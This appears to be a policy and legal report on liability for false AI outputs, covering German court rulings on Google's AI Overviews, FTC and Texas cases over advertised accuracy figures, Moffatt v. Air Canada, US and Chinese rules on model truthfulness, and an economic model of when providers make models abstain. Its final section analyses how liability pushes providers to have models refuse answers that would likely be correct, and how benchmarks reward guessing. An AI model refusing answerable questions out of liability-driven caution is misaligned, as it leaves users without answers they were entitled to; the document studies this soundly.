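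The two courts applied different laws. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it is responsible for a false statement. The perfume seller also did not complain that the AI had invented anything. But the courts disagree about how an ordinary user understands an overview and how much influence Google has over it, and those questions will come up again whichever law applies.

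The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach. It questions why Google should become the author by organising information in full sentences, when search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically. It also raises the concern that companies will restrict output too much if every generated answer counts as their own statement. The first point is a fair objection to the Munich court's reliance on wording and structure. But it does not answer the court's main point that the overviews contained claims found on none of the linked pages, which ranking alone would not add.

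Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment on an Oxford law blog, approves of the Munich ruling and sees German courts converging on the same result. That is too optimistic, since Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin judgment, and the plaintiff lost one of the cases on the list, decided in Frankfurt in September 2025. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview, but found that the overview a surgeon had complained about was not false.

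Other decisions do support the Munich decision. In September 2025 Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign group, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that the court had jurisdiction over the American company because Grok had posted in German, on a German-language account, about a German association.

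On 24 September 2026, Aachen Regional Court expressly followed the Munich ruling. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how AI Mode attributed another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits to a doctor. The doctor told Google about the mistake on the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. The court's finding that the claims were untrue did not depend on the burden of proof, because the doctor swore an affidavit and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

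The Aachen court added that Google could easily have checked the complaint by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the error. That may be true of a simple mix-up between two people, but it is risky as a general method, because a model that retracts statements when challenged may also retract a true one when a convicted fraudster complains. The linked pages are better evidence of whether the statement is true than the model's second answer.

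A Canadian tribunal considered a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a negligent misrepresentation case. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

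Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the Munich judgment. In July, Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026) listed the injunction as in force, and no appeal decision appears to have been published by early December. The appeal can go no further than Munich's higher regional court, because German law does not allow interim cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice may get its first chance to rule on AI-generated statements in a case from Hamm, where the higher regional court based liability on unfair competition law in May 2026 and, according to Vetrugno, allowed an appeal.

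## How consumer law holds sellers to advertised accuracy

In the Munich case, several claims about the publishers counted as untrue because Google could not prove them. Consumer protection law puts a similar burden on companies that advertise AI products, which must have evidence for an accuracy figure before they publish it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main national enforcer. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In a case about advertised accuracy, the FTC determines what the advertisement would lead a reasonable customer to believe, then checks whether the evidence the company had when it made the claim supports it.

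The FTC can win without proving an advertised accuracy figure wrong. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as 95% accurate without testing it, and the chatbot later scores 96% on a test. The company still deceived its customers, who would have assumed somebody had measured the figure. The FTC also doesn't need a general definition of a factual error, because it holds the company to what the company chose to promise.

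### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that the company neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

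The complaint contains three figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | The accuracy Workado advertised, which it took from the students' results on academic text |
| 74.5% | The students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text |
| 53.2% | The share of AI-generated non-academic text that the model recognised |

The first figure may well be correct for research abstracts. But Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain text, and had no test showing that it worked as well on that kind of text. It also said the tool could detect writing by Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had used only ChatGPT.

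The FTC has not always kept the two lower figures apart. When it announced the case in April 2025, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, put the product's true accuracy at "no better than a coin flip". Mufarrige heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau. But 53.2% is the tool's sensitivity, and the figure for accuracy is 74.5%. If both came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts, the share of human texts that the tool correctly cleared would be:

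2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

Out of 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, the tool would wrongly flag about 42, while a coin toss would flag about 500. Workado's claim was also indefensible at 74.5% accuracy, but a student accused of cheating would need to know what each figure measured.

The order became final in August 2025, after a 3-0 vote. Workado may advertise how well its detection products work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep this evidence, post a description of it online within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order normally lasts 20 years and does not require Workado to pay anything. It covers only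 products that detect AI-generated content, so the FTC would have to rely on section 5 itself to challenge claims about a Workado chatbot.

Workado's product is a classifier, which sorts each text into one of two groups. Testers know where each text came from, so they can count the ones it sorts correctly. A chatbot's answer has no such obvious unit to count, as the different scores for the ambulance answer showed.

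The requirement that the evidence match the advertised use also applies to generated text. A company could not advertise a legal research chatbot as 98% accurate based on a general knowledge test. But the FTC would first have to establish what the 98% figure measures. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will likely require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

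### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rates

Texas had already brought a case about generated text in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called these metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this.

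A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had published a much higher figure. It announced in a press release that its software had written more than a million summaries, with a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". The release also gave the rate as the equivalent decimal, "<.001", without a percent sign. The later figure is a hundred times lower, which would mean fewer than 10 severe hallucinations in a million summaries instead of fewer than 1,000. The software may have improved that much, or somebody may have added a percent sign to the old decimal.

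A hallucination rate also means little until the company explains what it counts. Suppose software writes 10,000 summaries of 20 sentences each. In 200 of them one sentence is false, and ten of those errors are severe. Hospital staff then correct eight of the ten. The company could truthfully report any of these rates:

| What the company counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a false sentence | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
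| False sentences | 200 of 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Sentences with a severe error | 10 of 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Sentences with a severe error after staff corrections | 2 of 200,000 | 0.001% |

The last row is a realistic possibility, since Pieces listed human supervision among the methods it used to keep its rate low.

Such a low rate is also hard to prove. By the calculation used earlier for medical devices, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours. Pieces had more than enough summaries, but only those that somebody compared carefully with the patient's records would count toward the 300,000.

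The case ended in an "assurance of voluntary compliance", with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. If Pieces advertises a metric for the output of its generative AI, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and about uses that could harm patients. The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that Texas could end it after one. Pieces also said it still believed its hallucination rate was accurate.

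A hospital that knows the definition and method behind a vendor's 0.001% rate can tell whether that figure belongs in the first or last row of the table, even though the settlement did not establish the true rate and Texas did not set a maximum.

### An airline's chatbot and the airline's own policy

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian case about a bereavement discount, the airline had not advertised any accuracy rate. The dispute was over one answer, and the standard for judging it was the airline's own policy.

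After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Nobody needed an expert to establish what the policy was or that the chatbot had misstated it.

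Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer bore the burden of proof, unlike in an advertising case. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers (2024) found all of this more likely than not in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

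Rivers decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, although the airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the judge faulted the plaintiff for offering no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. The difference makes sense because an airline knows its own refund rules and can test its chatbot against them before customers use it, while OpenAI cannot do the same for everything ChatGPT might say about everyone.

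Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights that would have cost 979.48 at the bereavement rate. Rivers awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument based on its contract terms because the airline did not supply them, and accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because the airline did not show what the fare was.

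The decision comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Its reasoning works best for facts that the seller decides, such as prices and refund rules. If the chatbot had misstated another country's visa rules, the correct answer would not have been on a page Air Canada controlled, and a customer would have had a harder time proving that the airline was careless.

### Italy's warnings about hallucinations

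Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law and has brought cases against AI companies for leaving out information. In June 2025 it began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that its chatbot may produce false information. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice that people were using an AI system. The AGCM closed the case in December after DeepSeek made binding commitments.

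Two more cases, against France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind the chatbot service NOVA AI, ended the same way in 2026. Under the commitments described in AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the companies must keep a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and tell people, before they register or pay, that the output may be unreliable and needs checking. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, while stating that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The AGCM did not find that any of the three had broken the law. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they could face fines.

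These commitments are easy to enforce because anyone can check whether the app shows the warning. The AGCM did not have to measure a hallucination rate or decide whether any answer was false. But the warning is the same whether a chatbot is wrong 1% or 20% of the time, so it does not help customers choose between products. It may even help the companies in other cases, since OpenAI and Google have both used their disclaimers as a defence against defamation claims.

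### Companies that promise nothing measurable

The FTC's recent cases also concern what companies say about their products. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC still pursues false claims about what an AI product can do but has cut back enforcement over the product's actual capabilities. In 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which had allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its product. CFO Dive reports that the settlement includes an $18 million judgment, of which Air AI's operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

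In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate large numbers of customer reviews. The FTC's previous leadership had objected that the tool did so without regard for accuracy. Mufarrige defends the reversal by arguing that a service should not be condemned merely because somebody could misuse it. That is a reasonable limit on liability for what customers do, but it also means that a company that makes no claims about accuracy faces little risk of FTC action when its product generates something false.

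A company can therefore protect itself by making vague claims that no test could disprove, such as "smarter answers for busy doctors". Pieces could comply with its settlement by deleting its hallucination rates, which would leave hospitals with less information than before. A competitor with a worse product and no published figures would not have attracted the attorney general's attention.

Some promises without numbers can still be tested. If a company says its chatbot checks every citation against a court database, the FTC can find out whether it does. Large customers can also insist on a figure in the contract, and Pieces said in 2023 that it guaranteed its hallucination rate that way. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot lacks that bargaining power. The EU AI Act prevents sellers of high-risk systems from staying silent by requiring them to declare a metric, but this duty does not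 cover ordinary chatbots.

In July, the FTC proposed another way to deal with vague marketing, which Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) explains. Under the draft policy statement, companies that market their AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information implicitly promise accurate, objective and useful output, within the limits of the technology. A company could then break the law by secretly designing its system to pursue other aims, even to comply with state laws. Hallucinations caused by technical limits would generally not raise the same concerns, so the proposal would do little for a customer whose chatbot makes mistakes.

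Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports the distinction between steering and hallucination but argues that treating accuracy as an implied promise departs from the FTC's policy on deception. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection is weak against the Workado order, because the FTC took the 98.3% figure from Workado's advertisements and compared it with published test results. It is much stronger against an implied promise, because the company has named no figure and the FTC would have to set the standard.

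## Who settles disputed political and scientific facts

The FTC could hold Workado to a figure the company had advertised. But if AI companies implicitly promise to be accurate about everything, as the FTC's draft policy proposes, someone has to decide what is accurate when governments, experts or voters disagree. Governments in the United States and China have started to claim that role through purchasing rules, threats of enforcement and tests before launch.

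### Unknown facts, conflicting authorities and value judgements

Some questions are disputed because nobody knows the answer yet. Whether a new drug prevents dementia, for example, remains open until somebody runs a large enough trial. Until then, the accurate answer is that it is unknown, and a confident "yes" is unjustified even if the trial later shows that the drug works.

In other cases the evidence exists, but an official body and most experts interpret it differently. A systematic review can help because the reviewers publish in advance which studies they will count and how they will grade them, so anyone can check whether the conclusion follows. This works best if neither side chooses the reviewers. A court can also decide what a company may publish without finding out what is true, as the Munich case showed.

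A dispute can also be about values, even if the wording sounds factual. Two economists may agree on every figure about a tax cut and still disagree about whether it "was a success", because one cares more about growth and the other about public debt. No study can settle that disagreement. Voters and legislators decide what the government does, and people can keep their own views. An adjudicator can only check the figures and ask what the speaker means by success.

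Many questions involve disputes about both facts and values. Studies can measure how common a vaccine's side effects are, but deciding whether healthy children should get it also requires a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

### The federal purchasing rules

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order against "woke AI", telling federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructed agencies how to apply them. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing.

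- "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

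The first principle deals sensibly with questions nobody can answer yet, but it is less useful when authorities conflict because it does not identify the reliable ones. The second is hard to apply neutrally because the order singles out one set of ideas. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and its list of objectionable concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Part of this subject can be measured. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers and reported in 2022 that applicants with distinctively Black names heard back about two percentage points less often. Whether this is systemic racism depends partly on the definition, but a model that left out the result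 would be less accurate.

Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card that summarises the model's training, known risks and test scores. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters, any changes made to comply with foreign law, and the results of bias tests. One such test uses paired prompts, such as requests for a poem praising a Republican senator and a poem praising a Democratic one. It can reveal unequal treatment, but not whether a disputed claim is true. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

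The agency that buys the model judges whether it complies. Its employees must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. Vought set no passing score and did not require an answer key or an outside judge, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same answer.

Hickok (2026) objects that the arrangement lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, fears that agencies will withhold contracts from companies that do not share the agencies' definition of truth. Both could be right, because an agency can accept the vendor's paperwork for a model it likes and invoke the vague principles against one it dislikes.

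The rules cover only what the government buys, exempt national security systems, and expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold AI models work, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). EFF opposes wider federal control of AI output but accepts that the government may generally choose what speech to buy.

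### State laws and "truthful outputs"

Trump showed less hesitation in a second order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued the memorandum. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", but does not define a truthful output. It also tells the FTC to explain when federal law overrides such laws. Its only example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it claims may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

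A definition would matter because discrimination laws mostly concern decisions. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of borrowers from one group and 15% from another will default. The lender could respond to such a law in several ways:

- It could change the 15% to 10%, which would make the prediction false.
- It could keep both predictions and offer everyone the same interest rate, which would change the decision but leave the output true.
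- It could discover that its records counted late payments more strictly for the second group, and correct the 15%. The altered output would then be the truthful one.

The FTC responded to the order on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, with a draft policy on implied promises of accuracy, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, obeying a state law does not excuse a company for secretly steering its model. The FTC gives the example of a company that trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but Arnold & Porter warns in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

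The possibility of disclosure weakens the FTC's case against state laws. A federal law implicitly overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both. But the lender could obey both by adjusting its predictions for Colorado and telling its customers so. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that prevents companies from complying with the FTC Act. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, for instance because a company cannot fully explain such adjustments to its customers. No court has ruled on either theory.

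Colorado repealed the original law before the FTC published its draft statement (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The replacement takes effect in January 2027, and the FTC thinks it "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land. The FTC had apparently not adopted a final version of its statement by early December 2026.

EFF and two other campaign groups raise a more basic objection, that no unaltered output exists to compare the altered one with. A base model is not much use for answering questions until its developers train it further, and to do that they have to choose which answers to reward. The objection is strong when the complaint is about emphasis, tone or which facts to include, but weaker when it is about a single established fact. If a model gives the right year for a battle and its developer secretly trains it to give another,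 the alteration is easy to identify. The FTC's theory therefore works best for deliberate falsehoods about settled matters, which are not what people usually argue about.

### Ranking presidents on antisemitism

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, treated a ranking of presidents as a matter of fact. He sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls this "a straightforward historical question". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last. The press release also calls Microsoft Copilot's answer misleading but does not list it among those that ranked him last.

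Bailey considered the rankings contrary to the facts because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, which established relations between Israel and several Arab states. The chatbots had cited other facts, and JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* mentions two: Trump's use in a speech of "shylock", an antisemitic term for a moneylender, and his 2022 dinner with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist.

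None of these facts contradicts the others, so the ranking depends on how much weight each deserves. Suppose a user gives one president 9 out of 10 for policy towards Israel and 2 for language and associations, and gives another 6 for each. The first president's overall score is:

9*w* + 2(1 − *w*), where *w* is the weight of policy

The second president always scores 6, so the first ranks higher only if policy counts for more than about 57% of the total. No historical record gives a correct value for *w*, and the marks out of ten are also judgements. Under the test German courts use for opinions, the ranking would count as one because evidence could not prove it true or false. Evidence could still show that a quotation used to support the ranking was invented.

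Other points in Bailey's letters were stronger. He objected to chatbots' answers about dates in America's founding, which can be checked against historical documents. He also asked whether the companies had deliberately made their algorithms treat political viewpoints differently while advertising them as neutral, which company records could show. But a low ranking for Trump is poor evidence of this, because a model could produce one without any political instructions, depending on its training data and the criteria it applied.

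In the letters, Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law and mentioned that the companies might lose a federal legal protection for online platforms. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier argues that Bailey could not use such threats to change how chatbots rank Trump. She cites *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that officials may not use their regulatory powers to suppress speech through private companies. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, adds that the law may not matter if companies find it easier to appease an official than to resist. A company can settle such a dispute by quietly changing its model, and the public would never learn whether the complaint was justified.

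### China's tests before launch

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed draft measures on generative AI. Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no provider could have guaranteed. The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, contain a much less strict rule, requiring providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of their output, in light of the type of service. They also replaced a ban on false information with a ban on "false and harmful information", but kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

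A provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. Technical requirements published in February 2024 describe how providers should test their models:

- They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
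- The model must refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, culture and history.

Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business conduct and other people's rights. Inaccuracy is listed mainly as a risk for specialised services such as medical information, where content counts as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the service.

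China's rules can therefore prohibit a true statement and allow many false ones. Journalists who tried DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Historians agree that the army killed people, though they disagree about how many. The CAC would probably not object if an ordinary chatbot invented a museum's opening date.

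Both the Chinese measures and the American purchasing rules let the state judge truth without defining it. The Chinese measures reach much further because they cover chatbots offered to the public and apply before launch. If an agency rejects an American company's model, the company can still sell to other customers or challenge the government in an independent court.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

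The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote the page and called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk, and attributed this to an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change. The CDC justified the change under the Data Quality Act, a law that requires agencies to publish objective information.

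The CDC first cited gaps in the research. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC also argued that studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine look back at medical records and could miss an effect in a small group of vulnerable children. It pointed out that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of infant vaccines, and called for more research on the aluminium in some of those vaccines.

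Medical societies replied that researchers had repeatedly looked for a link and found none. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. The 2012 review that the CDC quoted had also concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link with MMR. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 had an autism diagnosis. Vaccinated children had 0.93 times the autism risk of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The researchers also found no increased risk among children with autistic siblings.

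Other studies cover some of the gaps the CDC described. In 2013, Frank DeStefano and colleagues, then mostly at the CDC, compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no association between autism and total exposure to vaccine antigens (the substances that trigger an immune response) in the first two years of life. In 2025, a Danish study of 1.2 million children found no higher risk of autism among those who had received more aluminium from vaccines. Nearly all the children had received some, so the study mainly compared larger amounts with smaller ones. The rise in diagnoses is weak evidence for the CDC's position, since doctors have also widened the definition of autism and started to look for it more often.

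The CDC is right that these studies do not rule out every possible effect, but no study of any size could show that an effect is exactly zero. Studies can only limit how large it might be. About 1% of the Danish children had autism, and the upper end of the confidence interval is a 2% increase in that risk, so any extra cases would number at most about:

10,000 × 1% × 2% = 2 in 10,000 children

The best estimate was a slightly lower risk. The evidence is less direct for some other infant vaccines, so a careful writer might prefer "large studies have found no link" to "vaccines do not cause autism". Both statements fit the evidence much better than the suggestion that the question is entirely unsettled. In December 2025 an advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the research and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism.

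Anyone grading answers against the CDC's page would have had to reverse the grade for the same sentence overnight. The federal purchasing rules would not prevent this. If an employee of Kennedy's department reported a chatbot for answering "no", the department could decide that the model had failed to acknowledge uncertainty. The vendor could point to the principle's emphasis on scientific inquiry, but the department, which is also the customer, would decide the dispute.

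### Officials, experts or a report of the disagreement

Official arbiters give one public, dated answer, and someone is responsible for it. They are the natural authority on facts that officials create, such as a tax threshold. They also have a legitimate reason to care about other facts. The think tank FDD argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for health, legal and financial information.

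But officials can be wrong or have an interest in the answer, and a rule that makes them the standard spreads their mistakes to every model that follows it. In March 2020 the WHO posted as a "fact" that covid-19 was not airborne, and it took more than a year to acknowledge clearly that it was. Under such a rule, a model that repeated the WHO's claim would have been rated accurate while misleading its users. EFF warns that a future FTC could use its proposed power to punish answers about climate science, vaccine safety or American history. The CDC's new page shows how quickly a change of leadership can alter an official answer.

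Expert consensus is harder for one politician to change. Doctors and researchers in many countries, under different governments, have concluded from separate data that vaccines do not cause autism. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three experts who learned from the same textbook.

Experts can share an error for a long time. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in the early 1980s that a bacterium was involved, but a US National Institutes of Health panel did not recommend antibiotics for ulcers involving it until 1994. A model required to follow the consensus in 1985 would have rejected the correct explanation. Experts also have no special authority over values. Paediatricians can estimate how many infections a vaccine requirement would prevent, but their training does not qualify them to decide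 how far the state should be able to compel parents.

A model could instead report the disagreement and let the reader judge. This works best for disputes about values. A model asked to rank presidents on antisemitism, for example, could list the relevant facts and explain how different priorities lead to different rankings. On medical questions, reporting the disagreement would also avoid the false confidence that the FDA's discussion paper treats as a safety failure.

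An official body can create a disagreement among authorities just by changing its website. The CDC changed its page, but not because a large new study had found a link. A chatbot that only listed each authority's position would still have switched from "no" to "health authorities disagree", and a worried parent might have understood this as even odds. To avoid that, the chatbot has to explain how strong the evidence is on each side. Its developer then has to decide which studies to trust and which dissenters to mention, which makes the developer an arbiter too, with less public accountability than a government agency.

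The developer can at least publish the rules it uses, so that outsiders can test whether it applies them equally to claims from the left and the right. For the vaccine question in December 2025, such rules might have produced this answer: "Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. The CDC stopped endorsing that conclusion in November but did not cite a large new study that contradicts it." Readers can check both sentences, although a grader who used the CDC's page as the answer key might still have marked the first one wrong.

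## How liability changes what models will answer

A developer that does not want to decide a disputed fact, or to pay for getting one wrong, can have its model decline to answer. This protects the developer from legal claims but deprives users of answers that would have been correct. How strongly liability encourages abstention depends on how much the developer expects to pay for an error and how much it earns from a correct answer.

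### The answering threshold

Suppose that an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The provider gains *b* if it is right, loses *L* if it is wrong, and loses *s* if the model abstains, for example because annoyed customers leave. Then:

- the expected gain from answering is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- the expected gain from abstaining is −*s*

Answering pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which gives:

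*p* > (*L* − *s*)/(*b* + *L*)

If a right answer is worth 1 and abstaining costs nothing, the threshold depends only on the cost of an error:

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | The provider gains by answering when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Costly refusals lower the threshold. If *L* is 9 and each refusal costs the provider 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

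*L* is what the provider expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm. Suppose a false accusation costs its victim $100,000, but only one victim in 1,000 finds out, sues and wins. The provider's expected cost is $100, plus legal fees. Inventing a museum's opening date costs the provider almost nothing. A provider that cared only about liability would therefore set a high threshold for answering questions about people's crimes and answer nearly every question about museums.

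### Too many refusals or too few

A provider usually receives only a small part of what a right answer is worth. Someone who learns from a free chatbot that two medicines are dangerous together gains far more than the chatbot's owner earns from the conversation. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to society but only 0.1 to the provider, and the provider pays the full cost of a wrong one, 0.9. With no cost for abstaining:

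- the provider's threshold is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 90%
- the best threshold for society is 0.9/(1 + 0.9) = 47%

The provider's model would refuse every question on which it had, say, a 70% chance of being right, although answering would do more good than harm on average. To see how much this matters, take 1,000 questions on which the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0% to 100%:

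| Threshold | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no liability) | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| 47% (best for society) | 388 | 139 | 474 | 263 |
| 90% (full liability) | 95 | 5 | 900 | 91 |

Full liability does somewhat better than no liability here, although both are far from the best result. On easier questions, no liability does better. If the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, answering everything is worth 525, while answering only when the chance is at least 90%, as under full liability, is worth 181. Whether liability helps therefore depends partly on how accurate the model already is.

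The threshold is distorted because the provider bears a larger share of the harm than it receives of the benefit. If the provider in this example received a tenth of the benefit and paid a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be 47% again. A regulator could also leave liability alone and charge the provider about 0.43 per refusal, which would bring the 90% threshold down to 47%. The FDA's discussion paper counts needless refusals as failures, which has a similar effect.

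### Training a model to apply a threshold

A provider can easily choose a threshold, but the model also has to estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. Models learn from the usual tests to ignore that chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". For such a test, *L* and *s* in the formula above are both zero, so the threshold is zero.

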